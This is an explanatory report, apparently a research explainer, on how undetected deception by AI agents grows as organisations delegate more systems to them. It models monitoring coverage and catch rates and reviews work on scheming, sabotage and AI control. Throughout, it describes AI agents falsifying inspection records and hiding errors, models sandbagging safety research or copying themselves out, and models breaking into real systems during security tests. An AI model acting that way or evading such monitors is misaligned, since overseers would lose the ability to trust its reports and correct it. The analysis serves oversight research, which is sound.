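# How undetected deception risk grows as AI systems are given control over more systems

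## What is being handed over to AI systems, and what counts as undetected deception?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a large language model with tools that let it act through code, files, accounts or payments. It plans a task, acts, checks the result, and continues until it finishes or someone stops it. If an invoice is overdue, a chatbot can draft an apology, but an agent can also find the invoice, send the apology and, if given the bank login, pay the bill.

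Organisations are delegating work to such agents, which means giving them the access and authority to act in systems or make decisions where people did so before. This raises a safety concern because an agent can mislead people only about matters it handles, so each new matter is another on which it could mislead them, perhaps without anyone noticing. Whether undetected deception actually grows with delegation depends on how often agents deceive at all and whether monitoring keeps up with the work they do.

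### Access, authority and scope

Delegation can grow in three ways. Access is the set of files, accounts and machines the agent can reach. Authority is what it may do there without asking anyone. Scope is the number of systems it acts in.

A hypothetical water utility uses an AI agent to draft maintenance reports. The drafts are good, so a year later the utility lets the agent schedule repairs as well, and eventually adjust the pumps.

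| What the agent does | Access | Authority | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts maintenance reports | Reads sensor data and inspection notes | None; an engineer signs every report | The reporting system |
| Schedules repairs | Also edits the work calendar and orders parts | Books crews and spends up to a fixed limit | Reporting, calendar, purchasing, contractors' booking sites |
| Controls equipment settings | Also changes pump speeds and valve positions | Changes settings within a permitted range | All of the above, plus the controls at every pumping station |

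Access, authority and scope rise together in this example, but they can also rise separately. The utility could connect the agent to the pumps and still have an engineer approve every change, which would give the agent a lot of access but very little authority. It could also run the report-drafting agent at forty more depots, which would widen only the scope.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, draws nearly the same distinction between access and authority. An agent's tools determine its "action space", the set of things it can do in the world, while its autonomy depends on its configuration. The same coding agent can stop for permission at each step or carry out many steps from a single prompt, depending on its permission settings. Authority can therefore increase suddenly without any new software, which probably makes authority the easiest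 of the three to lose track of.

Stein points out that an agent with no tools for acting can still deceive its users. It can't do anything further by itself. While the utility's agent only writes reports, a false statement that a pump is sound does damage only if an engineer believes it and skips the repair. Once the agent also sets the pump speed, it can cause the damage itself and write the report on what happened.

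### How far delegation has gone

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from Stein and covers less than this description suggests.

Stein collected 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and had a language model sort them into tools that read data, tools that reason about it, and tools that change something. The 27% and 65% are shares of downloads, and only 36% of the tools themselves could change anything. One download may lead to many actions or none, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers that host the tools. Stein also warns that the data may mostly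 reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day. The figures therefore don't show that 65% of what agents do is act on the world. The upward trend still looks solid, since the action share of downloads rose even more steeply among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

The tools mostly act on software, which accounts for about 90% of server downloads. Stein found relatively few tools for high-stakes occupations, and those typically handled lower-stakes parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. Payments are the exception, as the number of servers that could execute them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Judging by public tools, an agent in charge of pump settings is still unusual, but this data would not include a utility's private tools.

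Evidence about authority is thinner. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations that deploy agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division limits an agent's authority, but only loosely, because an instruction such as "Bring the repair backlog down" sets the goal and leaves the agent to choose which pumps go without service. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, more than half of which involved delegating consequential tasks.

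Anthropic itself is near the far end of the range. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was above 90% in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary of the company's amended stock-market filing. By then each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic had warned in June that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, but quantity matters here because each engineer is responsible for all the code they contribute.

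Engineers still direct and review the work, so writing the code does not by itself give Claude authority over it. But an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it is merged, so engineers have handed some of the checking to Claude along with the writing.

A second figure, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, comes closer to measuring authority. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leads" is a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and it means the model does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The next level up is full autonomy, which Claude did not reach in any of the work Anthropic measured.

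To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and grouped them into types. Claude then studied how much AI took part in each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the rung. Because Claude models were assessing Claude's own work, an error that both models share would be hard to spot from outside, though the results may still be right.

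About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that pass dozens of separate tasks on to sub-agents. Few organisations are likely to use agents this extensively yet.

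### Deception without assuming intent

In everyday speech, deception implies intent, but nobody has settled whether language models have intentions. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the research, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by borrowing from the study of animal signals, in which a harmless hoverfly's wasp-like stripes can count as deceptive regardless of what the fly intends.

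Under their definition, a signal, which may be a statement, an action or a silence, is deceptive when three conditions hold. The receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts as would be reasonable given that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. For an AI system, "benefit" means progress towards whatever objective it pursues, so the system need not be able to feel enjoyment. The receiver can be a person, another agent, or an automated test that scores the system's work.

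The phrase "the sender's own belief" reintroduces some mental language, but an investigator can usually rely on the agent's records instead, comparing what the agent had read with what it reported. Here, deception means behaviour that systematically leads people to false beliefs and thereby helps the system reach some outcome, whether or not the system has intentions in the human sense.

The word "systematically" excludes falsehoods that language models produce by accident, such as references to books that do not exist. Chen and colleagues suggest three checks for distinguishing strategic falsehoods from accidental ones: whether the falsehood becomes more likely as the payoff from it rises, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does in a way that a controlled experiment could measure. A single false statement is therefore rarely enough to tell which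 kind it is, and somebody has to find the pattern or rerun the situation.

Researchers who keep intention in the definition of deception sometimes look for it in the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. A line such as "mark it done or the score will drop" would be hard to dismiss. But Chen and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether such text amounts to genuine intention, and the functional definition does not require intention.

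Suppose managers at the utility judge the agent by the share of inspections that crews complete on time. Whenever a station is about to miss its deadline, the agent records the inspection as complete, though no crew has been there. This is deception because the false entries lead the managers to believe that the pumps are sound, which keeps the agent's score high, and the utility keeps using the agent.

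Suppose instead that the agent misreads a date and mistakes last year's inspection for this year's. The managers end up with the same false belief about an equally neglected pump, but the agent has made an honest error. The sign of honest error is that the mistakes can occur anywhere, including where they make the agent look worse.

An AI system can break a rule openly, without causing anyone to believe something false. Suppose the agent is allowed to change pump speeds by up to 5%, but it changes one by 10%, logs the change and mentions it in the daily report. The engineers will know what happened. The change may still well be misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users would not approve of.

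Recklessness can do more harm than any of these without deceiving anyone. Suppose the agent is told to clear the repair backlog by Friday. It takes two stations out of service on the same night, ignoring a note in the file that each is the other's backup, and part of the town loses its water. The agent then truthfully reports that both repairs are done.

Real cases are seldom this easy to classify. The reckless agent would also be deceptive if it left the note out of its account of the outage and did the same after other outages whenever the full story would count against it. Public reporting sometimes groups the categories together too. KSL reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, a description that would cover all four of the utility's troubles.

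### From the act to a response

Undetected deception is deception that nobody responsible for the system has recognised, either yet or ever. When someone who can respond does discover it, the time since the act is the detection lag. For the false inspection entries to come to light through monitoring, five things have to happen in order:

1. Some system records what the agent did.
2. A monitor reads the record. A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that goes through an agent's activity looking for anything suspicious.
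3. The monitor flags the entry.
4. A person looks at the flag and recognises deception.
5. Someone acts, for instance by suspending the agent's permissions and sending a crew to the station.

The deception can go unnoticed at any of the first four. Even recording can be difficult. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical, and several parties hold the data without sharing it. The utility would have the same trouble as soon as its agent started booking contractors through the contractors' own websites.

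Monitoring coverage is the share of AI activity that monitors read. It falls when activity goes unrecorded or when monitors check only some of the logs. The catch rate is the share of deceptive actions within the monitored activity that somebody recognises as deceptive. A false entry for a completed inspection looks much like a true one, so a monitor that sees only the inspection log has little evidence to tell them apart. Making the monitor more suspicious raises the catch rate, but it also raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent activity that the monitor flags.

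Recognising deception is harder than it may seem, even before reviewers get tired. Srikumar and Nguyen's bank reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. At the utility, a clerk might see the flag, notice that no crew visited the station, correct the entry and file it as a typing error. Because the clerk hasn't recognised the entry as deception, the agent will make the same one next month.

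If an engineer recognises the pattern but nobody suspends the agent, the deception is no longer undetected. The pumps are still at risk, but the failure is now in the response. Software can also respond before anyone detects the deception. KSL reports that a screening system at Anthropic checks every action proposed by agents on the main internal platform and blocks some before they run. Such a block may stop a deceptive act without anyone learning that the agent was being deceptive.

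People can also discover deception without a monitor. For example, a crew on other business might open the pump house and see that nobody has touched the filters in two years. The detection lag is then however long it took before a crew had another reason to go there.

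## Why would handing over more systems make deception harder to notice?

At the water utility, a crew on other business happened to open the pump house and found the neglected filters. The more of the work the agent takes over, the fewer reasons any crew has to go there. The general argument that delegation leads to more undetected deception, and to worse consequences from it, has five premises:

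1. Some AI systems will sometimes deceive people.
2. Each system that people hand over to AI adds places and occasions for deception.
3. Checking grows more slowly than activity.
4. Systems depend on one another, so an unnoticed deception in one can do harm in others.
5. People come to rely on AI reports about the systems that AI runs.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that there will be more deception in total, unless the rate per task falls as fast as the number of tasks rises. The amount that goes undetected will also rise if the utility keeps catching the same share. If the agent falsifies one inspection entry in a thousand and the engineers catch half of those, ten times as many entries will mean ten times as many false ones that nobody catches, but each false entry will be no harder to notice than before.

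A given deception becomes harder to notice when checking doesn't keep up with the number of systems the AI controls. If the utility has ten times as many log entries and the same two engineers to read them, they will catch a smaller share of the false ones. Relying on AI reports also makes deception harder to notice, because engineers who know the state of the pumps only from the agent's own dashboard have nothing independent to compare the inspection log with, however carefully they read it.

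The harm from each undetected deception depends mostly on how systems are connected. A false entry at one station becomes more dangerous once a purchasing agent relies on it to cancel an order for spare parts and the town's emergency planners count that station as a working backup, even though the number of deceptions hasn't changed. Relying on AI reports also adds to the harm, because deceptions take longer to discover and have more time to do damage. A utility could therefore have fewer undetected deceptions than last year and still be in more danger from them.

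### Where the argument comes from

Early versions of this argument were about catastrophe rather than inspection logs. *What failure looks like*, published in 2019 by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, contains most of it. Christiano described a slower failure in two parts, doubting the stereotyped picture in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

One reason is that machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, but much of what they want is hard to measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. An AI system trained to lower the count could help to prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it, and either would look like success. This is the same problem as the utility's inspection score, on a larger scale. An ordinary performance target can lead to behaviour that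 misleads people, even if nobody plans it. People would probably be slow to notice, because the figures they would check are the ones the system is improving.

The other part is about systems that seek influence, which Christiano thought training might produce by accident. Such a system would behave well as long as good behaviour brought it more influence, so people would see a good record and hand over more. The danger is a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Because the systems depend on each other, each failure puts others into situations their training did not cover, and they fail as well.

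In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course, comparing mass delegation to taking on 100 billion employees. Once those employees do nearly all the work, nobody else can do it, and they are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to go back. No water utility is anywhere near that position, but a mild version of it seems quite likely. After the engineers who knew the pumps have retired, switching the agent off is an expensive response to a mere suspicion.

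The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the general worry into an explicit argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He assigned a probability to each of six premises and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Two of the premises help explain why delegation might continue despite the danger. Carlsmith thought it likely that organisations would have strong incentives to deploy capable agents. He also gave a 40% chance that agents which seek power in unintended ways would be much easier to build than agents which don't, while still looking attractive enough to deploy.

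Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), examines a kind of deception he calls scheming, in which a model performs well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. He put the chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer at about 25%, given models that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. A good test record doesn't rule out deception, because a schemer and an honest model could keep identical inspection logs for years, until something important was at stake.

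In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. One category is diffusion of responsibility, where many organisations' systems cause harm together and no single organisation is clearly to blame. They imagine companies automating their management one after another and trading more and more with each other, until people can no longer follow or steer what the whole network is doing. Diffuse responsibility can also make deception harder to detect. If the utility's agent misleads a contractor's agent, which passes the false information on to the emergency planners, it isn't obvious whose job it would be to recognise the deception.

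Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human participation, these institutions have less need to serve people, and those who lose economic influence also find it harder to keep political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI or overtly hostile systems.

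Their argument supports the premises about dependence and reliance, but not the premise that AI systems deceive, because people could lose control in this way even if every AI report were honest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such gradual scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about undetected deception doesn't need that assumption. The utility could keep the same model for ten years and still create more room for deception by connecting it to more stations.

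### Is there good evidence that AI systems deceive?

Much of the evidence comes from simulations. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments in which leading models worked as agents in invented high-stakes situations. Some covertly changed code, some helped users commit fraud, and some mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling most resembles the utility's false inspection entries, because it corrupted a record that later decisions relied on.

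Christopher Summerfield and colleagues think researchers have been reading too much into results of this sort. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on AI scheming with the attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach human language to apes. One chimpanzee signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people took this as the invention of a new word, but the chimpanzee could equally have been signing about the water and the bird separately. When researchers later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, they found that many of his signs followed prompts from his trainers.

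Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, attribute human motives to models, and often lack both proper control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming would be. If a scenario makes blackmail the obvious next move, a model that blackmails may just be continuing the story.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most concerning behaviour appears only in stress tests that researchers built to elicit it. This makes it hard to estimate how often AI systems deceive in practice, because a deception rate from such a test is very weak evidence of how often they would deceive at a water utility, for example.

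The more modest premise that some AI systems will sometimes deceive holds up better against the objection. It doesn't require anyone to decide what a model wanted, and researchers can test it by varying how much a model gains from a falsehood. Summerfield and colleagues would like to see more controlled comparisons of this sort. CSIS adds that the researchers who run the stress tests can neither fully explain the behaviour nor confidently prevent it. It would therefore be rash to assume that deception will never occur in ordinary use.

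The idea that a model may just be continuing a story is also less comforting than it was in 2025. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. These cases show that a model can cause real damage while acting out what it has been told is an exercise. They don't establish the premise, because breaking into a system is not in itself deception.

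### Do organisations delegate only what has proved reliable?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will take on more work but doubt that this gives unreliable systems more opportunities to do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an AI system would have to perform well in less important settings before anyone let it make important decisions. A system that misread its instructions or ignored common sense would fail at that stage. Poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, so companies have a reason to insist on good performance first.

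Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for and that better AI will help detect. They also don't want safety to depend on the AI system being trustworthy, so they would use controls from other industries, such as audits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes out of range.

The utility roughly followed their recommendation by starting the agent on reports and giving it control of the pumps only later. But the false inspection entries improved the figure the managers were using to judge the agent. A trial period removes the errors that people notice, including clumsy deception, but it leaves successful deception in place and may even lead the managers to give the agent more authority. Such a trial probably reduces deception overall, but people will miss a larger share of what remains.

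A good record may also stop being a good guide to how the agent will behave once its authority grows. When the agent could only draft reports, it never had the chance to damage a pump and then write a misleading account of what happened. Its honest reports are evidence of how it behaves without control of the pump, and it may behave differently once it has that control.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, an organisation can address this by auditing the agent against something the agent doesn't control. If the utility sent a crew to one randomly chosen station every month, it would find the false inspections fairly soon. Where organisations run such audits, handing over another system need not add much undetected deception.

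Organisations may not wait for such evidence before they delegate more. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude led grew from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, which is very fast if trust is meant to be earned gradually. This is probably a poor guide to how quickly a water utility would delegate, though, because an AI company's staff are unusually keen to use the technology, and much of their work is software, which they can test easily before it does any harm.

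### Can checking keep up?

The utility could start the agent at forty more depots in an afternoon, but it would need years to train more engineers who can judge whether a pump schedule makes sense. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that AI systems are easier to understand when people run only a few and put more work into each one. He thought that running many systems with less human work on each was one of many factors that make the situation somewhat worse, and that removing almost any one of these factors would still leave some risk.

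The obvious solution is to use AI for the checking too. After finding the four break-ins, Anthropic searched for others in about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models had done. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. People could never have read that much, so checking can keep up with activity if checks done by AI count.

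When people use AI to speed up the checking of other AI systems, they know about one system mainly through another and rely more on AI reports. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a practical concern. Its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on AI agents and missed an entire set in which the models had internet access. That set included the fourth break-in. The company noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

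More delegation could also make checking more effective, because an agent that deceives in many places gives people many chances to catch it.

### How Anthropic applies the argument to its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a version of the argument under the heading "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The threat is that a model with powerful tools and permissions inside an organisation could, without being asked, use them to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic is mainly concerned about its own internal use and considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was then relying heavily on two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and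 data generation.

Anthropic considers eight ways undetected deception could lead to catastrophe, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model might hold back its effort on safety research in general or undermine particular projects. It might plant weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use, or corrupt the data used to train later models. It might copy itself outside the company or keep running inside it without permission. It might also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

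Safety research matters so much on this list because the company uses it to decide whether to trust the next model. If a model distorted the results, the staff might give its successors access and authority based on false evidence. The premises about dependence and relying on AI reports would then both apply.

Anthropic now defines the threat more narrowly than it used to. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the threat "sabotage" and included cases in which a model inadvertently altered safety research. The August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out something important, because most of the harm in the recent incidents at OpenAI looked incidental to him rather than part of a deliberate plot.

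Anthropic's argument that the risk is small depends heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If the claim is true, finding no severe misalignment in the records is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. It also lists among the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

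Anthropic reasons that a model would have to make many attempts to cause most of the harm that internal use makes possible. It expects that many of these attempts would be monitored, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that the company would then respond. In effect, Anthropic accepts that more use creates more opportunities for misconduct, but denies that its checking has fallen too far behind.

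Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise a serious attempt at deception if it caught one, because the company already detects and tolerates some lesser misalignment, and a serious attempt might not look very different. The utility's clerk similarly failed to recognise that the false inspection entry was serious.

Anthropic is also less sure that it would find misalignment that appears only in particular contexts than misalignment that appears in many. Mowshowitz objects that those contexts could be ones where the model is confident it isn't being tested, or where it has a lot to gain. The same objection applies to any organisation that trusts an agent with important work because it behaved well on unimportant work.

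In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "very low", but said the risk was higher than for previous models and that the company would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report.

Webull reported that Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but still thought these known behaviours were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic moved from a "very low" rating to a more cautious one partly because it was less certain after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though it believed its existing arguments would probably still support "very low".

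The new rating therefore reflects Anthropic's lower confidence in its own assessment, not a measured increase in deception after it handed over more systems. The change is still relevant to the argument because models had broken into real systems without the company noticing at the time. Mowshowitz emphasizes this because Anthropic's case depends on its ability to notice such things, and it began the review that uncovered the break-ins only after the events at OpenAI. However, the break-ins happened during security tests, while Anthropic's reasoning about repeated attempts concerns everyday internal use, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the company monitors that use.

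*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review written on behalf of METR. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Their agreement is some evidence that the risk is low, but they could not check the company's account against its underlying records.

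Anthropic also included Claude's review of the alignment assessment. This is a mild case of relying on AI reports about AI, since people at METR reviewed the assessment too. As Mowshowitz notes, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the assessment itself, which would make good results weaker evidence that the models are safe.

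## How fast does the risk grow, in numbers?

Nobody can work out from a rating such as "low" how much the risk would change if an organisation handed over ten times as much work. A short formula gives a rough idea. It has four inputs:

- N is the number of actions an agent takes in a given period, such as a year.
- p is the share of those actions that are deceptive.
- c is the monitoring coverage.
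- d is the catch rate.

The agent takes N × p deceptive actions. Monitors read a share c of them, and somebody recognises a share d of those, so the organisation catches c × d of the total. The expected number of undetected deceptions, U, is what remains:

U = N × p × (1 − c × d)

Suppose, for illustration, that the water utility's agent takes 1 million actions a year and that 1 in 100,000 is deceptive. Monitors read 99% of the activity, and the utility recognises 90% of the deceptive actions they read. The agent then deceives people about 10 times a year, and the utility misses an average of 1.1 of these deceptions. If the deceptions are unrelated, the utility will miss none in about one year out of three.

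Now the utility gives the agent ten times as much work. If nothing else changes, U also grows tenfold, to 11. But the new work probably includes systems that are harder to watch, such as contractors' booking sites that keep their own logs. If these lower the average coverage to 80% and the average catch rate to 70%, U grows to 44.

| Illustrative case | Deceptive actions a year | Coverage | Catch rate | Caught | Missed (U) |
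|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million actions | 10 | 99% | 90% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 million actions, same oversight | 100 | 99% | 90% | 89 | 11 |
| 10 million actions, weaker oversight | 100 | 80% | 70% | 56 | 44 |
| 10 million actions, monitors read everything | 100 | 100% | 90% | 90 | 10 |

This can happen even if oversight of the new systems isn't terrible. If the utility still monitors the old work as closely as it did before, these averages imply coverage of about 78% and a catch rate of about 67% on the new work. The managers might even see the result as good news, because they now catch 56 deceptions a year instead of 9.

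To keep U at 1.1 with ten times the work, the utility would have to raise c × d to about 0.989. With a catch rate of 90%, c × d is only 0.9 even if monitors read everything, which leaves U at 10. The utility would therefore have to raise the catch rate as well as coverage.

### How good are the inputs?

A rate of one deceptive action in 100,000 may be optimistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used another model to grade replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In about 259 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it hadn't. It misstated or invented tool results in about 207, and falsely told users it was working in the background in about 8.

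If the utility's agent falsely reported finished work as often as GPT-5.4 did, a million actions would include about 2,600 false reports. With the oversight in the first row of the table, the utility would miss about 280 of them. But GPT-5.4's rate comes from chat replies, which differ from pump inspections, and many of the falsehoods were probably trivial or obvious to the user. The graders also didn't check whether each one was systematic. The right p for deceptions that matter to a water utility may therefore be much lower, though nobody has measured it.

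Newer models don't reliably have a lower p either. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, false claims about tools roughly tripled, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while false claims of background work fell by half.

The formula also assumes that monitors are as likely to read a deceptive action as an innocent one. If the agent is ten times as likely to deceive in the 1% of its activity that no monitor reads as in the rest, U rises from 1.1 to 2.0, although the utility's coverage is still 99%. Measured coverage can therefore be misleading, because the unread activity may differ from the rest.

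The utility also can't work out U just by counting the deceptions it catches. Catching 9 in a year means it has missed about 1 if c × d is 0.89, but 21 if c × d is 0.3.

### How many deceptions are undiscovered at any moment?

Some deceptions that monitors miss are discovered later, as when the crew found the neglected filters. The detection lag determines how many are still doing damage on a given day. When new deceptions occur at a steady rate, the average number undiscovered is that rate multiplied by the average lag. Similarly, if 20 customers enter a shop each hour and stay for half an hour, about 10 are usually inside.

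If the utility's monitors miss two deceptions a month and each takes seven months to discover, about 14 are undiscovered at any moment. Seven months is an assumption, but a plausible one. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. That is only one case, and it involved unauthorised access rather than deception.

If there were ten times as many deceptions and the lag stayed the same, 140 would be undiscovered. If the utility also cut the lag to a week, about 5 would be undiscovered, fewer than before it expanded. Faster discovery can therefore offset a lot of growth, even if it comes too late to prevent the deceptions.

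However, organisations will tend to underestimate the lag. If the utility connected its agent to the pumps six months ago, it can't yet have observed a lag longer than six months there. Some deceptions may also never be discovered. If one in ten never is, the utility's stock of undiscovered deceptions will grow by between two and three a year on top of the 14.

### What does a clean audit prove?

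Suppose the engineers pick 300 inspection entries at random, send crews to check them, and find that every entry is true. This shows that the agent probably falsifies fewer than 1 in 100 entries, but not that it falsifies none.

This follows from the rule that if an event hasn't occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The rule works for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even complications in their series of operations.

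The 3 comes from a short calculation. If a share r of entries is false, the chance that n independent entries are all true is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n. With 300 entries, any rate above 1% would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time.

A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 false entries in a million. To get the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the rate in the utility example, the engineers would have to check about 300,000 entries and find no false ones. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper about detecting AI-written text, gives an exact figure of 2,995 clean samples to get below 1 in 1,000. The paper also warns that samples with a shared origin may not be independent. If the utility's 300 entries come from ten depots, and the agent is either honest or dishonest throughout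 each depot, the engineers have in effect checked only ten independent samples. The exact calculation then gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of depots where the agent is dishonest.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every false entry they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if they recognise none, a clean audit provides no evidence that the entries are true. At the utility, a crew that visits the station will recognise nearly all false inspection entries, but a clerk at a desk may recognise none.

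Williams and colleagues had to allow for this when they looked for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They found none. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate at about 1 in 230,000, but they put it at about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their automated audit was certain to notice a new type only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Even this weaker limit depends on the assumption about the audit, and the evidence for that assumption was one fairly common behaviour that the same method would have found before an earlier release.

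A second AI reviewer may not help much. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates the benefit of an audit by multiplying the chance that it catches a fault the first check missed, the chance that the auditors report what they catch, and a factor for the quality of the evidence. By this estimate, an auditing agent from the same model family reveals at most about 6% of the missed faults of any type. The inputs are assumptions, including that an internal team reports only 60% of what it catches, so the 6% is only illustrative.

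Clean test results for single actions are harder to interpret when harm takes several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) considered a dangerous task with four stages and an agent that had failed all 40 tests, ten at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it could make only 10. An agent that saves its work from one day to the next is probably closer to the second case.

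Developers can learn more from a test that finds no misbehaviour by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models go on to answer billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 but is almost certain to appear among a million.

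Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each test query would produce the bad behaviour, even when that probability was tiny, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such a forecast is much more informative than a count of zero, but the researchers had to know which behaviour they were looking for.

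### Does wider use make deception easier to catch?

Suppose the utility runs 50 copies of the same agent, all falsify inspections in the same way, and each has a 10% chance of being caught. The chance that all 50 escape is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The utility therefore has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one, compared with 10% if it ran a single copy.

On average, the utility still misses 45 of the 50 false entries. But the engineers need only one detected entry to know what to look for, and they can then search the old records for the 45 missed entries and correct the fault in every copy.

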